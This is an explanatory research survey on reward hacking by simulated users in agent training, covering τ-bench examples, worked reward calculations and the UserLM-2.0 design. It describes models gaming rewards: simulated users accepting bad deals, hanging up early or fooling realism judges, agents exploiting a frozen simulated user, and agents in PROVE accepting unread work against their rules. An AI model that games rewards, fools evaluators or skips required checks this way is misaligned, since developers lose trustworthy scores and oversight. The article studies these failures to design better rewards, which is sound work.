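# Reward hacking by simulated users in the training of AI agents

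## What a simulated user is and how it can come to have a reward

A simulated user is a language model that plays the human side of a conversation. Developers give it a goal and often a character, such as an impatient customer who wants to exchange a lamp. It then talks to a second AI system, the agent, whose job is to help. Research groups use simulated users to test agents and, increasingly, to train them. Training with rewards can lead to reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through behaviour that defeats the reward's purpose. Theemphasis is usually on reward hacking by the agent, but developers sometimes train the simulated user too, with its own reward. A simulated customer that agrees to everything or ends the conversation early may then score higher than one that behaves like a real customer.

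### Why agents practise on simulated users

In its simplest form, reinforcement learning means letting a model try a task many times, scoring the attempts and making the better ones more likely. Lin and Tomlin (2025), in *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*, point out that this works well for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. It is much less clear how to do it for tutoring, or for any other job in which the model deals with a person, because someone has to play that person during training.

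*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reasons for not hiring people: conversations with them are costly, hard to reproduce and hard to scale. *MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent on 165 customer-service tasks, with eight conversations per task on each of 25 passes, or roughly 33,000 conversations in one training run. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of the simulated user at about six cents per task.

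### One conversation, from private goal to score

Many of the experiments in this area use *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. GPT-4 plays a customer with a private goal, which is a written instruction that the agent cannot see. The agent reads and changes a company database through software tools and has to follow the company's policy. The conversation ends when the simulated user produces an end signal (a token or phrase that closes the conversation, here a fixed stop marker) or when the agent has used up its thirty actions. A program then checks whether the database matches the one correct final state and whether the agent's messages contain the facts the customer asked for. The agent gets a score of 1 if both hold and 0 otherwise, and the simulated user gets no score.

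Yao and colleagues print a full conversation about a desk lamp. The simulated customer's private goal is to exchange a water bottle for a bigger one and a desk lamp for a less bright one, preferably powered by an AC adapter, then by battery, then by USB. If the agent asks for confirmation, the customer should exchange only the lamp. The customer opens by asking for both exchanges, gives an email address that turns out not to exist, and passes the identity check with a name and postcode. It then describes the lamp it wants quite accurately.

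The agent, GPT-4o, searches the stock and offers two lamps with AC adapters, a black one with medium brightness for $135.24 and a silver one with low brightness for $143.02. The customer's old lamp had medium brightness, so only the silver one is less bright. The simulated customer picks the black one. Before making the exchange, the agent lists the old and new lamps with "medium" next to each and asks for a yes or no. The simulated customer answers yes, the agent updates the database, and the simulated customer sends the end signal. The score is 0 because the correct final state includes the silver lamp.

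Yao and colleagues classify this as an agent failure because the agent could not find the right lamp in a complicated inventory. That seems a little harsh, since the right lamp was on the list, though the agent should not have offered the other as a match. In discussing the benchmark's limits, they acknowledge that the simulated user authorised the wrong lamp without checking its features. They argue that real customers also vary in skill and knowledge, and that a good agent has to cope with this. That is a fair defence of a test, but it is weaker for training, where the same lapse can occur thousands of times.

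Barres and colleagues extended the benchmark a year later as τ²-bench, with GPT-4.1 as the user. They kept the retail and airline tasks and added 114 telecom tasks in which the simulated user has tools of its own, for instance to switch off airplane mode on a mock phone. The simulated user can end a conversation by signalling that its goal is satisfied, that it is being transferred to another agent, or that its instructions do not cover the situation. In telecom, a program scores success by checking the final state of the mock world, such as whether the phone has service. Human annotators who read the transcripts found errors by the simulated user in 40% of retail conversations and 47% of airline ones, against 16% in telecom, where the phone's state constrains what the user can do. Errors that made the task impossible occurred in 12%, 13% and 6% of conversations, respectively. Strong models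 now score close to the maximum on τ²-bench, as *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes, but it is still used for training.

### Learning from whole conversations

Zhao and colleagues describe a training loop that is typical. The agent gets a task, and GPT-4o plays the customer. The two hold eight separate conversations about the same task, which come out differently because both models sample their words with some randomness. Each conversation earns a reward of 1 if the agent completed the task within the rules and 0 if it did not. The question is then how much each conversation should change the agent, and the answer is to compare it with the other seven. This is the group-relative advantage, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics:

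$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of conversations in the group, $r_i$ is the reward of conversation $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage; the mean and the standard deviation run over the whole group. Suppose two of eight conversations succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the agent's words in the two successes more likely and its words in the six failures less likely. If all eight succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the agent nothing. (In practice developers add a small constant to the denominator, so that the computer does not divide by zero.)

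The advantage applies to the conversation as a whole, so every token the agent produced in it gets the same value. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, give the example of a turn that asks for a missing date and a turn that repeats a failed search, which receive identical credit. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, tried several ways of giving different turns different rewards, and found that the choice mattered less than how the whole conversation is scored.

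Only the agent learns in this loop. Zhao and colleagues mask the customer's words out of the calculation, so GPT-4o writes the customer's side of every conversation without ever changing, which makes it a frozen simulated user.

A developer who has some way to score the customer can train the simulated user by the same method, masking out the agent's words instead. *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways of making a simulated user. The simplest is to write a prompt for an existing model. It takes more work to fine-tune a model on records of real dialogues, so that it imitates what people wrote. Neither involves a reward for how the conversation goes. Reinforcement learning does, and it appeals to developers who want a simulated user that pursues a goal over many turns rather than one that merely sounds right.

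Phan and colleagues write the two kinds of training down as separate objectives, which makes the situation easy to see:

$$J_{\text{sim}}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\,[R_{\text{sim}}(c, \rho)] \qquad\qquad J_{\text{agent}}(\theta; \hat{\phi}) = \mathbb{E}\,[R_{\text{agent}}(c, \tau)]$$

The left-hand formula is the average reward of a simulated user with weights $\phi$ over tasks $c$ and its outputs $\rho$ (each a single reply or a whole conversation). The right-hand formula is the average reward of an agent with weights $\theta$ over its conversations $\tau$ with a simulated user whose weights are fixed at $\hat{\phi}$. Phan and colleagues first train the simulated user with group-relative advantages, then freeze it and train the agent. Other developers use co-training, which updates both in the same run.

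Developers write the reward function $R_{\text{sim}}$. It can reward the simulated user for sounding human, covering every item of its private goal, reaching a deal, or ending the conversation at the right moment, and the simulated user learns to increase the function's output. If the simulated user agreed at once and sent the end signal in the highest-reward conversation of a group of eight, training makes both actions more likely.

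### When a yes is empty

An empty acceptance is agreement to a proposal that the private goal gives no reason to accept. Accepting the black lamp is an example. The lamp has the AC adapter, but under the goal, power source matters only when choosing among less bright lamps, and the black lamp is not less bright. It is also $7.78 cheaper, but the goal does not include price.

Compare another conversation that Yao and colleagues print. The simulated customer wants a full-size keyboard with clicky switches and a coloured backlight, and tells the agent that the backlight is important. There is none in stock. It promptly settles for a keyboard with no backlight at all. On the page this looks much more like caving in than the lamp does, but the private goal provides for exactly this fallback, so the acceptance is reasonable. (The conversation failed anyway, because the agent processed the keyboard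 alone and the system then refused a second exchange on the same order.)

Whether a simulated user's acceptance is reasonable depends on its private goal. In one τ²-bench airline task, the traveller will pay up to $500 for two seats and wants to book only one if the price is higher. Agreeing to two seats would be reasonable at $480 but not at $520, even if the user said exactly the same words. Someone who read the transcript without knowing the private goal could not tell whether the acceptance was reasonable.

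The test works only if the private goal has some content. Lin and Tomlin describe a simulated shopper instructed to buy the best entry-level espresso machine for the money. It accepts more or less the first decent machine it is offered, and they note that nothing in the prompt gives it a reason to refuse. A real buyer would think about cleaning the machine every week and would look at a second and a third. With a goal this vague, there is no good way to tell whether the simulated shopper's acceptance is empty, and the problem is more with the goal than with the acceptance.

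Empty acceptances seem to be fairly uncommon when they aren't rewarded. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) had seven models play the user in 2,618 conversations on the τ-bench family of tasks, and used another language model to grade each simulated user against its private instructions. They counted 134 cases of "goal deviation", which includes stopping too early, abandoning the goal, and accepting a forbidden or insufficient outcome. By comparison, there were 480 cases in which the user gave information away before the agent had asked for it. Where goal deviation occurred, the agent's pass rate was about 52 percentage points lower on average. Some of that gap may come from hard tasks on which both the user and the agent fail, but the direction makes sense. These benchmarks score the final state that the private goal calls for, so when a customer accepts the wrong lamp, the agent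 usually fails too. A reward for the agreement itself would instead count that acceptance as a success.

### Three problems that look alike in a transcript

A simulated user can be overly agreeable for different reasons, and it isn't always possible to tell which from a transcript. It helps to know which model's weights changed, and on what reward.

Reward hacking by a simulated user means that it has learned to game its own reward, which can happen only if its weights were trained on one. The simulated user in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) is a candidate, since part of its reward depends on how it ends the conversation. Such a reward makes hacking possible, but showing that it happened requires evidence that the reward rose while the behaviour it was meant to encourage got worse.

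A simulated user can also be agreeable without any such training. GPT-4 received no reward for accepting the black lamp. Lin and Tomlin attribute this agreeableness to the training that turns language models into helpful assistants, which makes them likely to comply even when they are playing a patient or a customer. The effect on scores can be large. Phan and colleagues report that the same GPT-5.5 agent succeeds in 63.6% of τ-bench conversations with real people and in 82.4% to 84.4% when one of three frontier models plays the user. Agreeableness accounts for only part of that gap, because assistant models also explain themselves more clearly than people do. But none of the gap comes from a reward for playing the user, so calling it reward hacking would lead a developer to try to fix a reward function that does not exist.

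When a simulated user is frozen, meaning its weights don't change during training, it is just part of the agent's environment. If it has a weakness, the agent will tend to find it. Lin and Tomlin predicted in 2025 that if some adversarial message could coerce a simulated user into cooperating, reinforcement learning at sufficient scale would discover it. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports a case of "user-simulator hacking" in which an agent kept earning high rewards with the simulated user it trained against while its performance on τ²-bench declined. In this case the agent is hacking its own reward, since the simulated user doesn't have one.

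Co-training makes these distinctions harder to draw because it updates the weights of the simulated user and the agent at the same time. A simulated user that starts out agreeable can learn to be more so while the agent learns to rely on its agreeableness, and both rewards rise.

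## When agreeing, stopping or conceding pays

Whether a simulated user gains from an empty acceptance depends on what its reward measures. Developers have tried four main rewards: the agent's success score, which both models share; the simulated user's private gain, such as the money it saves; the agent's failure, which makes the test hard; and realism, or how much the simulated user sounds like a person. Under each of these rewards, the simulated user can score well in some way without playing the customer well.

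### A buyer with a limit of 100

The following example is invented. A simulated buyer's private goal is to get a used bicycle for at most 100. The agent is the seller and cannot see the limit. The two hold four conversations about the same bicycle:

- A: the buyer accepts a price of 130 at turn 2.
- B: the buyer settles at 95 after 8 turns.
- C: the buyer walks away after 10 turns without an acceptable offer.
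- D: the buyer hangs up at turn 1.

Conversation B has the best outcome, and C is reasonable if the seller won't come down. A is an empty acceptance, and in D the buyer hasn't tried.

The table gives the buyer's reward under four reward functions, with the group-relative advantage in brackets. The shared reward is 1 for a deal, less 0.05 for every turn. Private gain is the limit minus the price, divided by 100, and zero without a deal. The failure reward is 1 if there is no deal and 0 otherwise. The last column pays 1 whenever the buyer sends the end signal, again less 0.05 a turn, and assumes that it does so in all four conversations. (Realism is missing because it depends on a judge's opinion, which nobody can work out from the deal.)

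| Conversation | Shared reward | Private gain | Agent's failure | End signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: accepts 130 | 0.90 (+1.21) | −0.30 (−1.71) | 0 (−1.00) | 0.90 (+0.85) |
| B: settles at 95 | 0.60 (+0.66) | 0.05 (+0.81) | 0 (−1.00) | 0.60 (−0.72) |
| C: walks away | −0.50 (−1.35) | 0 (+0.45) | 1 (+1.00) | 0.50 (−1.24) |
| D: hangs up | −0.05 (−0.53) | 0 (+0.45) | 1 (+1.00) | 0.95 (+1.11) |

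As a check on one entry, the four shared rewards have a mean of 0.2375 and a standard deviation of about 0.547, so the advantage of A is (0.90 − 0.2375) / 0.547, or about 1.21.

### Sharing the agent's success score

Under the shared reward, training reinforces the bad deal most, at +1.21, and discourages patient refusal most, at −1.35. The reward does not depend on the price. A scores higher than B only because it is six turns shorter, which reduces its turn penalty by 0.30. Without that penalty, both deals would score +1, and the buyer would still learn that paying 130 is as good as paying 95.

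Shared rewards are an old idea in this field. In *Transferable Dialogue Systems and User Simulators*, Tseng, Dai and colleagues (2021) trained a dialogue system and a simulated user together on MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about topics such as hotels and trains. Both models received one of their rewards, which was based on the conversation's success minus a small penalty per turn. *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (2022) describes much the same method, but with a reward of simply 1 for success and 0 for failure.

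Neither rewarded agreement itself, though. Success meant achieving the user's goal, and Tseng and colleagues required the system to find a match for that goal and answer every question correctly. They report no shortcuts. Both models got better at responding to requests and stopped repeating themselves. Success in conversations between the two rose from 58.0% to 71.6%. On a fixed set of test conversations, the system improved less, from 66.7% to 69.4%, or from 79.4% to 85.7% when the researchers supplied a correct record of what the user wanted. Some of the larger gain may therefore come from the two models adapting to each other, although the measurements aren't strictly comparable.

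The same fix partly works for the invented buyer. If a deal counts only at 100 or less, conversation A earns −0.10 instead of 0.90 and its advantage falls to about −0.22, while B's rises to +1.55. Holding out for ten turns still has the worst advantage, −1.24, so a buyer who faces a stubborn seller would learn to give up sooner.

When the agent is usually right, a simulated user can also score well by agreeing without checking. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines a related case, in which two AI agents check each other's work. The rules allow an agent to accept the other's work only after reading its complete log, but a message limit keeps the log from arriving. An agent earns 10 if its verdict on the work is correct. If the work is correct with probability $p$, accepting it unread earns $10p$ on average and rejecting it earns $10(1-p)$. The agents solved about 87% of their tasks,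 so accepting unread work would earn about 8.7 on average, while rejecting it, as the rules required, would earn about 1.3. With Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, both agents accepted without the log in 65% of episodes. They learned to do this from feedback stored in their memory, with no change to their weights. Training on the same feedback would presumably strengthen the habit.

The obvious fix is a penalty for accepting bad work. Suppose that accepting earns +1 if the work is correct and $-(1+\lambda)$ if it is not, while rejecting earns −1 and +1 respectively. Blind acceptance then has the higher average reward whenever

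$$p - (1-p)(1+\lambda) > (1-p) - p, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \lambda < \frac{4p-2}{1-p}.$$

The penalty has to exceed about 11 at $p = 0.87$, 36 at 0.95, and 196 at 0.99. A penalty that a developer sets early in training can therefore become too small as the agent improves. The same argument applies to a simulated customer who shares the agent's success score. If the agent nearly always lists the right lamp, checking the brightness before saying yes is hardly worth a turn.

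Luo and colleagues instead reward verdicts based on evidence. A correct verdict after reading the log earns +1, and a wrong one earns −1. Without the log, rejecting earns 0 and accepting earns −1, even if the work is fine. Accepting without the log is therefore never worthwhile, whatever $p$ is, and neither is rejecting everything once logs are available. After training, both agents accepted without the log in only 1% of episodes. Similarly, a developer could reward a simulated customer's acceptance only when the customer has seen the facts that its private goal depends on.

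### Private gain

A buyer who earns what it saves has every reason to refuse 130. The empty acceptance has an advantage of −1.71 and the good deal has the highest, +0.81. The trouble is that hanging up at once earns exactly as much as holding out for ten turns, since both end without a deal and both score zero. (Negotiation games such as Deal or No Deal also give nothing to either side without an agreement.)

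Hanging up has a positive advantage because the bad deal pulls the group's average below zero, so ending without a deal is better than average. If the buyer hung up in A as well, the good deal would have an advantage of +1.73 and the three conversations without a deal −0.58 each. Training therefore encourages hanging up while the simulated user still makes losing deals, which is likely to be early on. Later, good deals would discourage it, if the simulated user still stays on the line long enough to make any.

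A turn penalty removes even that protection. With 0.05 off per turn, the rewards become −0.40, −0.35, −0.50 and −0.05. Hanging up now has an advantage of +1.64 and the good deal −0.15. In general, bargaining beats hanging up only if

$$q \cdot g > c \cdot k,$$

where $q$ is the chance of an acceptable deal, $g$ the gain from it, $c$ the penalty per turn and $k$ the number of extra turns it takes. Here $g$ is 0.05 and $c \cdot k$ is 0.35, so a buyer who was certain of getting the bicycle for 95 would still do better to hang up.

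The chance $q$ depends on the agent. *MAPoRL* (2025) analyses two language models that can either collaborate on a question or work alone. It similarly concludes that a model trained on its own reward with a partner that seldom collaborates learns to work alone. When both models train, they collaborate if the joint pay-off is high enough. Early in co-training, a weak agent could be a similarly uncooperative partner for a simulated buyer if it almost never offers a price below 100.

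### The agent's failure

A developer who wants a demanding simulated user may reward it when the agent fails. The simulated user can then get the maximum reward of 1 by ending the conversation immediately. Ending it after ten turns can earn the same reward, but the longer conversation gives the agent time to succeed.

Agreeing can also be rewarded here, depending on what counts as failure. Suppose the agent succeeds only if the buyer gets the bicycle within its limit. Accepting 130 then also counts as a failure for the agent, and the rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 1. The good deal has an advantage of −1.73 and everything else has +0.58, so training discourages only the behaviour the developer most wants. The customer who accepted the wrong lamp in τ-bench would have received the full reward.

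This problem appeared in research on training environments before it appeared in the current simulated users. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) notes that an adversary rewarded for the agent's poor performance has an incentive to build tasks that are far too hard or impossible. It takes its remedy from *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), which rewards the adversary for regret instead of failure. Regret is estimated as a second agent's score on a task minus the first agent's score. An impossible task gives zero regret because both agents fail. In the bicycle example, a buyer who hangs up on two different sellers gets no reward. The remedy is probably less secure for conversations than for web pages, because a page is the same for both agents, while a simulated user could learn to tell them apart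 and hang up on only one.

Another approach is to subtract points for conversations in which the simulated user misbehaves. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, search for instructions that make a simulated user difficult. They change its prompt and leave its weights alone, but the score they maximise has the same incentives as a training reward:

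$$R_{\text{adv}} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} S_j - \beta\,(1 - C)$$

Here $S_j$ is 1 if the agent completed subtask $j$ of $m$, and $C$ is 1 if the conversation is valid. In a valid conversation, the simulated user conveys everything the agent needs and behaves naturally, consistently and in pursuit of its goal. A buyer who hangs up at turn 1 scores $-\beta$, while one who behaves properly and gets everything it wants scores −1, the lowest score for a valid conversation. Hanging up therefore scores lower than any valid conversation if $\beta$ is above 1, and Sharma and colleagues use 5.

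With this score, Sharma and colleagues still found users who were hard to serve. On 50 τ-bench retail tasks, the estimated chance that GPT-5.6 Sol completes a task in all four attempts fell from 29.6% to 11.2%, and every first attempt at a conversation was valid. Many of the instructions they found tell the user to hold back a detail until a certain stage, and some tell it to change or withhold consent just before the agent commits. The result depends on the language model that judges validity, which agreed fairly well with two human annotators (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.68 and 0.84). They warn that if a model also had to judge the agent's success, the search could end up exploiting that judge's errors.

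Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Training Against Soft Users*, do train the simulated user's weights to resist. Its reward for a turn is

$$r^U_t = -w_{\text{prog}}\,\Delta s_t + w_{\text{rat}}\,q_t,$$

where $\Delta s_t$ is how far the turn moved the user's estimated state of mind towards the one the agent is aiming for, and $q_t$ is a judge's verdict: 1 for a rational reply, −1 for an irrational one and 0 if the verdict is unreadable. They added the judge because a user who always refuses is unrealistic and one who always agrees teaches the agent nothing. The weights matter. An irrational refusal that stops all progress earns $-w_{\text{rat}}$, which is more than a rational concession earns whenever $w_{\text{prog}}\,\Delta s_t$ exceeds $2w_{\text{rat}}$.

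In Liu and colleagues' bargaining task, the agent was the buyer, and a seller trained to resist was, a little surprisingly, easier to deal with than one trained only to imitate human sellers. The larger of their two agents succeeded in 68.9% of conversations with the resisting seller and 62.1% with the imitating seller. When they counted only successes in which the seller had behaved rationally, the figures were 7.3% and 25.9%. One possible reason is that the reward follows an estimated state of mind and not the price. Calling this reward hacking would require evidence that the seller's reward rose as its concessions got worse. The judge may also be too strict about bargaining, since the turns on which it matched human labels 91.8% of the time came from conversations about giving to charity.

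### When the end signal counts as satisfaction

If a developer treats the end signal as evidence that the customer is happy, hanging up becomes another shortcut to reward. In the last column of the table, hanging up has the highest advantage, +1.11, followed by the bad deal. The good deal has a negative advantage because it took eight turns.

This reading of the end signal occurs in practice. An evaluation prompt in *EgoBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, tells the evaluator to take a bare "STOP" from the simulated user to mean that its needs are fully satisfied. That is harmless if the simulated user has no stake in the answer. But even without a reward, simulated users sometimes stop too soon. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) had to add instructions to τ²-bench telling the simulated user that consenting does not complete a task, and that it should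 wait for the agent to report the outcome before sending the end signal.

A developer can make stopping conditional on the private goal, and the reward published in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* penalises early endings. But the condition has to test more than whether the user raised the goal. A check in *ARGUS* (2026) fails a simulated user who says goodbye before raising every item on its list, but it passes an item once the user has asked for it, even if the agent refused. This check would fail the buyer who hangs up at turn 1 but pass one who asks for a bicycle at 100 or less and then pays 130.

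### Realism and its judge

Rewarding the simulated user for realism may not prevent this, even though real customers don't usually accept whatever they are offered. In training, another model nearly always judges what is realistic, and the simulated user learns to produce whatever that model scores highly. If the judging model isn't shown the buyer's limit, it may score a friendly "sounds good, thanks" just as highly at a price of 130 as at 95.

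Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, have a judge compare each generated reply with what the real person wrote. The judge's score $s$ runs from 1, if the real reply looks more human, to 7, if the generated one does. The reward is $(\min\{s, 5\} - 1)/6$, so a score of 5, 6 or 7 earns the same 0.67. They introduced the cap because simulated users in early experiments had learned to seem more human than real people. The cap removes the incentive to score above 5, but a reply can still get a 5 it doesn't deserve. When people were shown a real and a generated chat reply, they took the generated one for the real one 57% of the time, which suggests that the training had not merely fooled the judge.

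A weaker judge is easier to fool. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) used a small language model as the judge and got very long replies, needless clarifying questions, word-for-word repetition and several alternative replies in parentheses. One simulated speaker became excessively polite and kept affirming what the other had said. This agreeableness came from the reward, unlike the kind that assistant models already have. Filters and a length-based reward stopped some of these tricks but led to others. A much stronger judge was harder to fool, but it was too expensive to use in training.

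Training a classifier on real conversations doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, a simulated user learned to satisfy a fixed classifier within 75 training steps by writing longer messages over fewer turns. Only 11.3% of its conversations then passed the final test of naturalness, compared with 42.0% for a simulated user trained without any realism reward. In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) also warn that when the evaluator is a language model, a reported improvement may reflect a better fit to the evaluator rather than to real users.

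### The shortcut has to happen first

A simulated user may not learn a shortcut even if it would increase its reward, because group-relative training changes the probability of behavior the model has tried. If a simulated buyer never hangs up during training, hanging up cannot be directly reinforced.

The buyer doesn't have to take a shortcut often for training to reinforce it. If the buyer takes one with probability $h$ in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in a group of $G$ conversations is $1 - (1-h)^G$. For $h$ = 1%, that is about 4% with four conversations, 8% with eight and 47% with 64. Training also reinforces a rare success strongly. If one conversation in a group earns 1 and the rest earn 0, its advantage is $\sqrt{G-1}$, or about 2.65 in a group of eight.

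Empty acceptances are probably common enough for training to reinforce them. In Jain and Sandhu's conversations, goal deviation came to about 5% even though it wasn't rewarded. At that rate, about a third of groups of eight would contain at least one case. Their category is broader than empty acceptance, but it includes stopping early, which can also earn reward.

How soon a shortcut takes over is harder to predict. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) examined 325 training runs in which small models could cheat on programming problems, and recorded the first step at which at least half of the attempts were cheating. That step came earlier when models made more attempts per problem, as the formula would suggest, and when the problems were ordered from easy to hard. But some models that cheated more at the start took longer to reach it, so a low rate of empty acceptance before training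 does not show that a simulated user is safe to reward.

The intended behaviour also has to occur by chance before training can reinforce it, and it is often less likely to occur. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that models settled on strategies with an immediate reward before they discovered the intended one. The invented buyer is in the same position, since it can hang up in one message but needs eight turns of bargaining to get the bicycle for 95.

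## UserLM-2.0: a simulated user rewarded for finishing its task

Starting from a model that already imitates people can make the intended behaviour more likely before it is rewarded. Gul, Laban and colleagues did this in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, published in October 2026. They trained a language model on real people's messages to chatbots and then used reinforcement learning to keep it on task. Their simulated user, UserLM-2.0, earns a reward for raising every item on a list of sub-goals, sounding like a real user and ending the conversation at the right time. They also trained several versions on other rewards, so readers can see which shortcuts earned reward.

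### A predecessor that stopped at the wrong time

*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) introduced the predecessor, UserLM-8B. The researchers trained it on 343,951 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats with ChatGPT, to predict the person's next message instead of the chatbot's. After the last reply in each conversation, it had to predict an end signal.

In some ways this worked well. On a separate set of real conversations, UserLM-8B scored 63.5 out of 100 for ending conversations where the real person had (an F1 score, which penalizes both early and missed endings). Assistant models that were only prompted to play the user scored between about 1 and 15, because they hardly ever ended a conversation. When the agent said it didn't know the answer and suggested another topic, UserLM-8B also stuck to its question 95% of the time, compared with 71% for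 GPT-4o.

Yet when Naous and colleagues used the model to simulate 650 conversations about mathematics and programming, they set the probability of its end signal to zero. This was one of four restrictions meant to compensate for the model's small size. Microsoft recommends the same restrictions to other researchers in its documentation for the model, and its sample code blocks the end signal.

Gul and colleagues give an example in which UserLM-8B ends the conversation before asking the agent for everything it was supposed to. In their tests, it raised 64.2% of its sub-goals on average and sent an end signal in only 37.5% of conversations, so it often failed to stop. UserLM-8B was never trained with a reward, so neither fault is reward hacking, but both show why a developer might want to reward a simulated user for ending conversations well.

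### The four parts of the reward

Gul and colleagues began with Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, and trained it to imitate the human side of about 168,000 WildChat conversations. For the reinforcement learning, they gave it roughly 10,000 tasks and had it hold eight conversations about each. The agent was Qwen3.5-9B, an ordinary chatbot with no tools, whose weights stayed fixed. A conversation ended when the simulated user sent the end signal or, failing that, after its sixth message. Its reward was

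$$r_{\text{overall}} = r_{\text{quality}} \times (r_{\text{coverage}} + r_{\text{naturalness}} + r_{\text{termination}}).$$

Quality is either 1 or 0. It is 0 if the simulated user copies its instructions word for word, repeats one of its own messages, or starts writing the agent's side of the conversation. Quality multiplies the rest of the reward, so any one of these faults makes the total reward 0.

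Coverage is the share of sub-goals that the simulated user raises, as judged by a language model. If the user raises three out of five, coverage is 0.6.

The naturalness reward comes from a discriminator, a small classifier that estimates the probability that a real person wrote the messages. The reward is 1 if the estimate is above 50% and 0 otherwise.

The simulated user receives a termination reward of +0.2 if it sends the end signal after raising all its sub-goals, −0.2 if it sends the signal with any of them missing, and 0 if it never sends the signal. A sub-goal counts once the simulated user raises it, whether or not the agent does anything useful about it.

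No part of the reward depends directly on the agent's replies. The judges and the discriminator receive only the simulated user's messages and a description of its goal. Gul and colleagues tried adding the agent's replies to the discriminator's input, but the discriminator could then tell real conversations from simulated ones perfectly, because the chatbots in WildChat write differently from Qwen.

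### Five sub-goals

The table shows rewards calculated from the formula for a task with five sub-goals, assuming a quality score of 1. Gul and colleagues do not report these values.

| Conversation | Coverage | Naturalness | Termination | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises all five, sounds natural, ends properly | 1.0 | 1 | +0.2 | 2.2 |
| Raises all five, sounds natural, never ends | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
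| Raises three, sounds natural, never ends | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Raises three, sounds natural, ends early | 0.6 | 1 | −0.2 | 1.4 |
| Raises all five, sounds unnatural, ends properly | 1.0 | 0 | +0.2 | 1.2 |

A simulated user that ends the conversation after three sub-goals earns 0.8 less than one that completes a natural conversation and ends it properly, and 0.2 less than one that carries on aimlessly until the messages run out. But it still earns more than one that completes the conversation and sounds unnatural, because naturalness alone adds 1 to the reward.

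For this to make early ending profitable on average, stopping would have to improve the chances of sounding natural a great deal. Let $p_3$ be the probability that the discriminator passes a conversation that ends after three sub-goals, and $p_5$ the probability that it passes a complete one. Ending early has the higher average reward only if

$$0.6 + p_3 - 0.2 > 1 + p_5 + 0.2, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p_3 - p_5 > 0.8.$$

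For a conversation that ends after four sub-goals, the difference would have to exceed 0.6. A difference this large seems unlikely, particularly because the discriminator also receives a summary of the user's goal. The real conversations in its training data always fulfil that summary, so it can learn that an incomplete conversation is probably simulated.

Training could still reinforce early ending in individual groups. For example, seven of eight conversations might be complete but unnatural and earn a reward of 1.2, while the eighth ends early, sounds natural and earns 1.4. The eighth then has an advantage of about +2.65. A reward of 2.2 would give it the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of its lead. The penalty for early ending therefore works only if some other conversations in the group score higher.

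### Hiding the list

The easiest way for the simulated user to get full coverage is to recite the sub-goals. Gul and colleagues anticipated that it could put everything into its first message or paraphrase the sub-goals one after another.

The naturalness reward discourages the first version, because real people don't usually write that way. In real conversations of up to six messages, the first message included 56% of the sub-goals on average. The figure was between 70% and 77% for two of the assistant models prompted to play the user.

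Paraphrasing is harder to catch, so Gul and colleagues give the list of sub-goals only to the judge. The simulated user gets a vague summary of its goal. For example, one real person in WildChat asked for eight topics for a four-hour cybersecurity workshop for executives, then asked for eight more, and then asked what 1% of 40 million is. The summary includes only that the user wants to plan and generate topics for a cybersecurity workshop, so paraphrasing it would probably leave out some of the sub-goals.

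The simulated user has to be able to work out the sub-goals from the summary, or the reward would be mostly luck. Gul and colleagues therefore had a language model list what the real person wanted and then rewrite the list to remove any details that the summary didn't contain. (Naous and colleagues had already found that a simulated user with a fully detailed goal tends to parrot it, and had used vague summaries for that reason.)

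Because the list is hidden, the simulated user risks a penalty when it ends the conversation. If it has raised everything with probability $p$, ending earns $0.2p - 0.2(1-p)$ on average, or $0.4p - 0.2$, which is better than never ending only when $p$ is above 50%. The longer the list, the harder it is to be confident of having covered it. UserLM-2.0 sent an end signal in 98% of conversations with one sub-goal but in only 66% of those with seven. The six-message limit probably contributes to the drop too, since seven sub-goals leave little room for a separate goodbye.

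The rewards also depend on a fallible judge, another copy of Qwen3.5-9B. When Gul and colleagues compared it with a stronger model, it was off by an average of 0.77 sub-goals per conversation. With five sub-goals, an error of one changes the coverage reward by 0.2 and can turn a termination reward of +0.2 into −0.2. The judge gave real conversations an average coverage of only 85.6%, even though the sub-goal lists came from those conversations, so some endings that deserved a reward must have received a penalty.

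### Retraining the discriminator

A simulated user trained with a fixed discriminator learned to fool it within 75 steps. Gul and colleagues read the conversations and found that the simulated user had settled on a narrow range of message lengths and turn counts that passed almost every time.

The remedy in UserLM-2.0 borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces imitations while another, the discriminator, learns to detect them. The discriminator is retrained every 25 steps on equal numbers of real and simulated conversations. Half the data comes from the latest 25 steps and the rest from earlier in training. Simulated conversations that fool the current discriminator therefore become training data for the next one.

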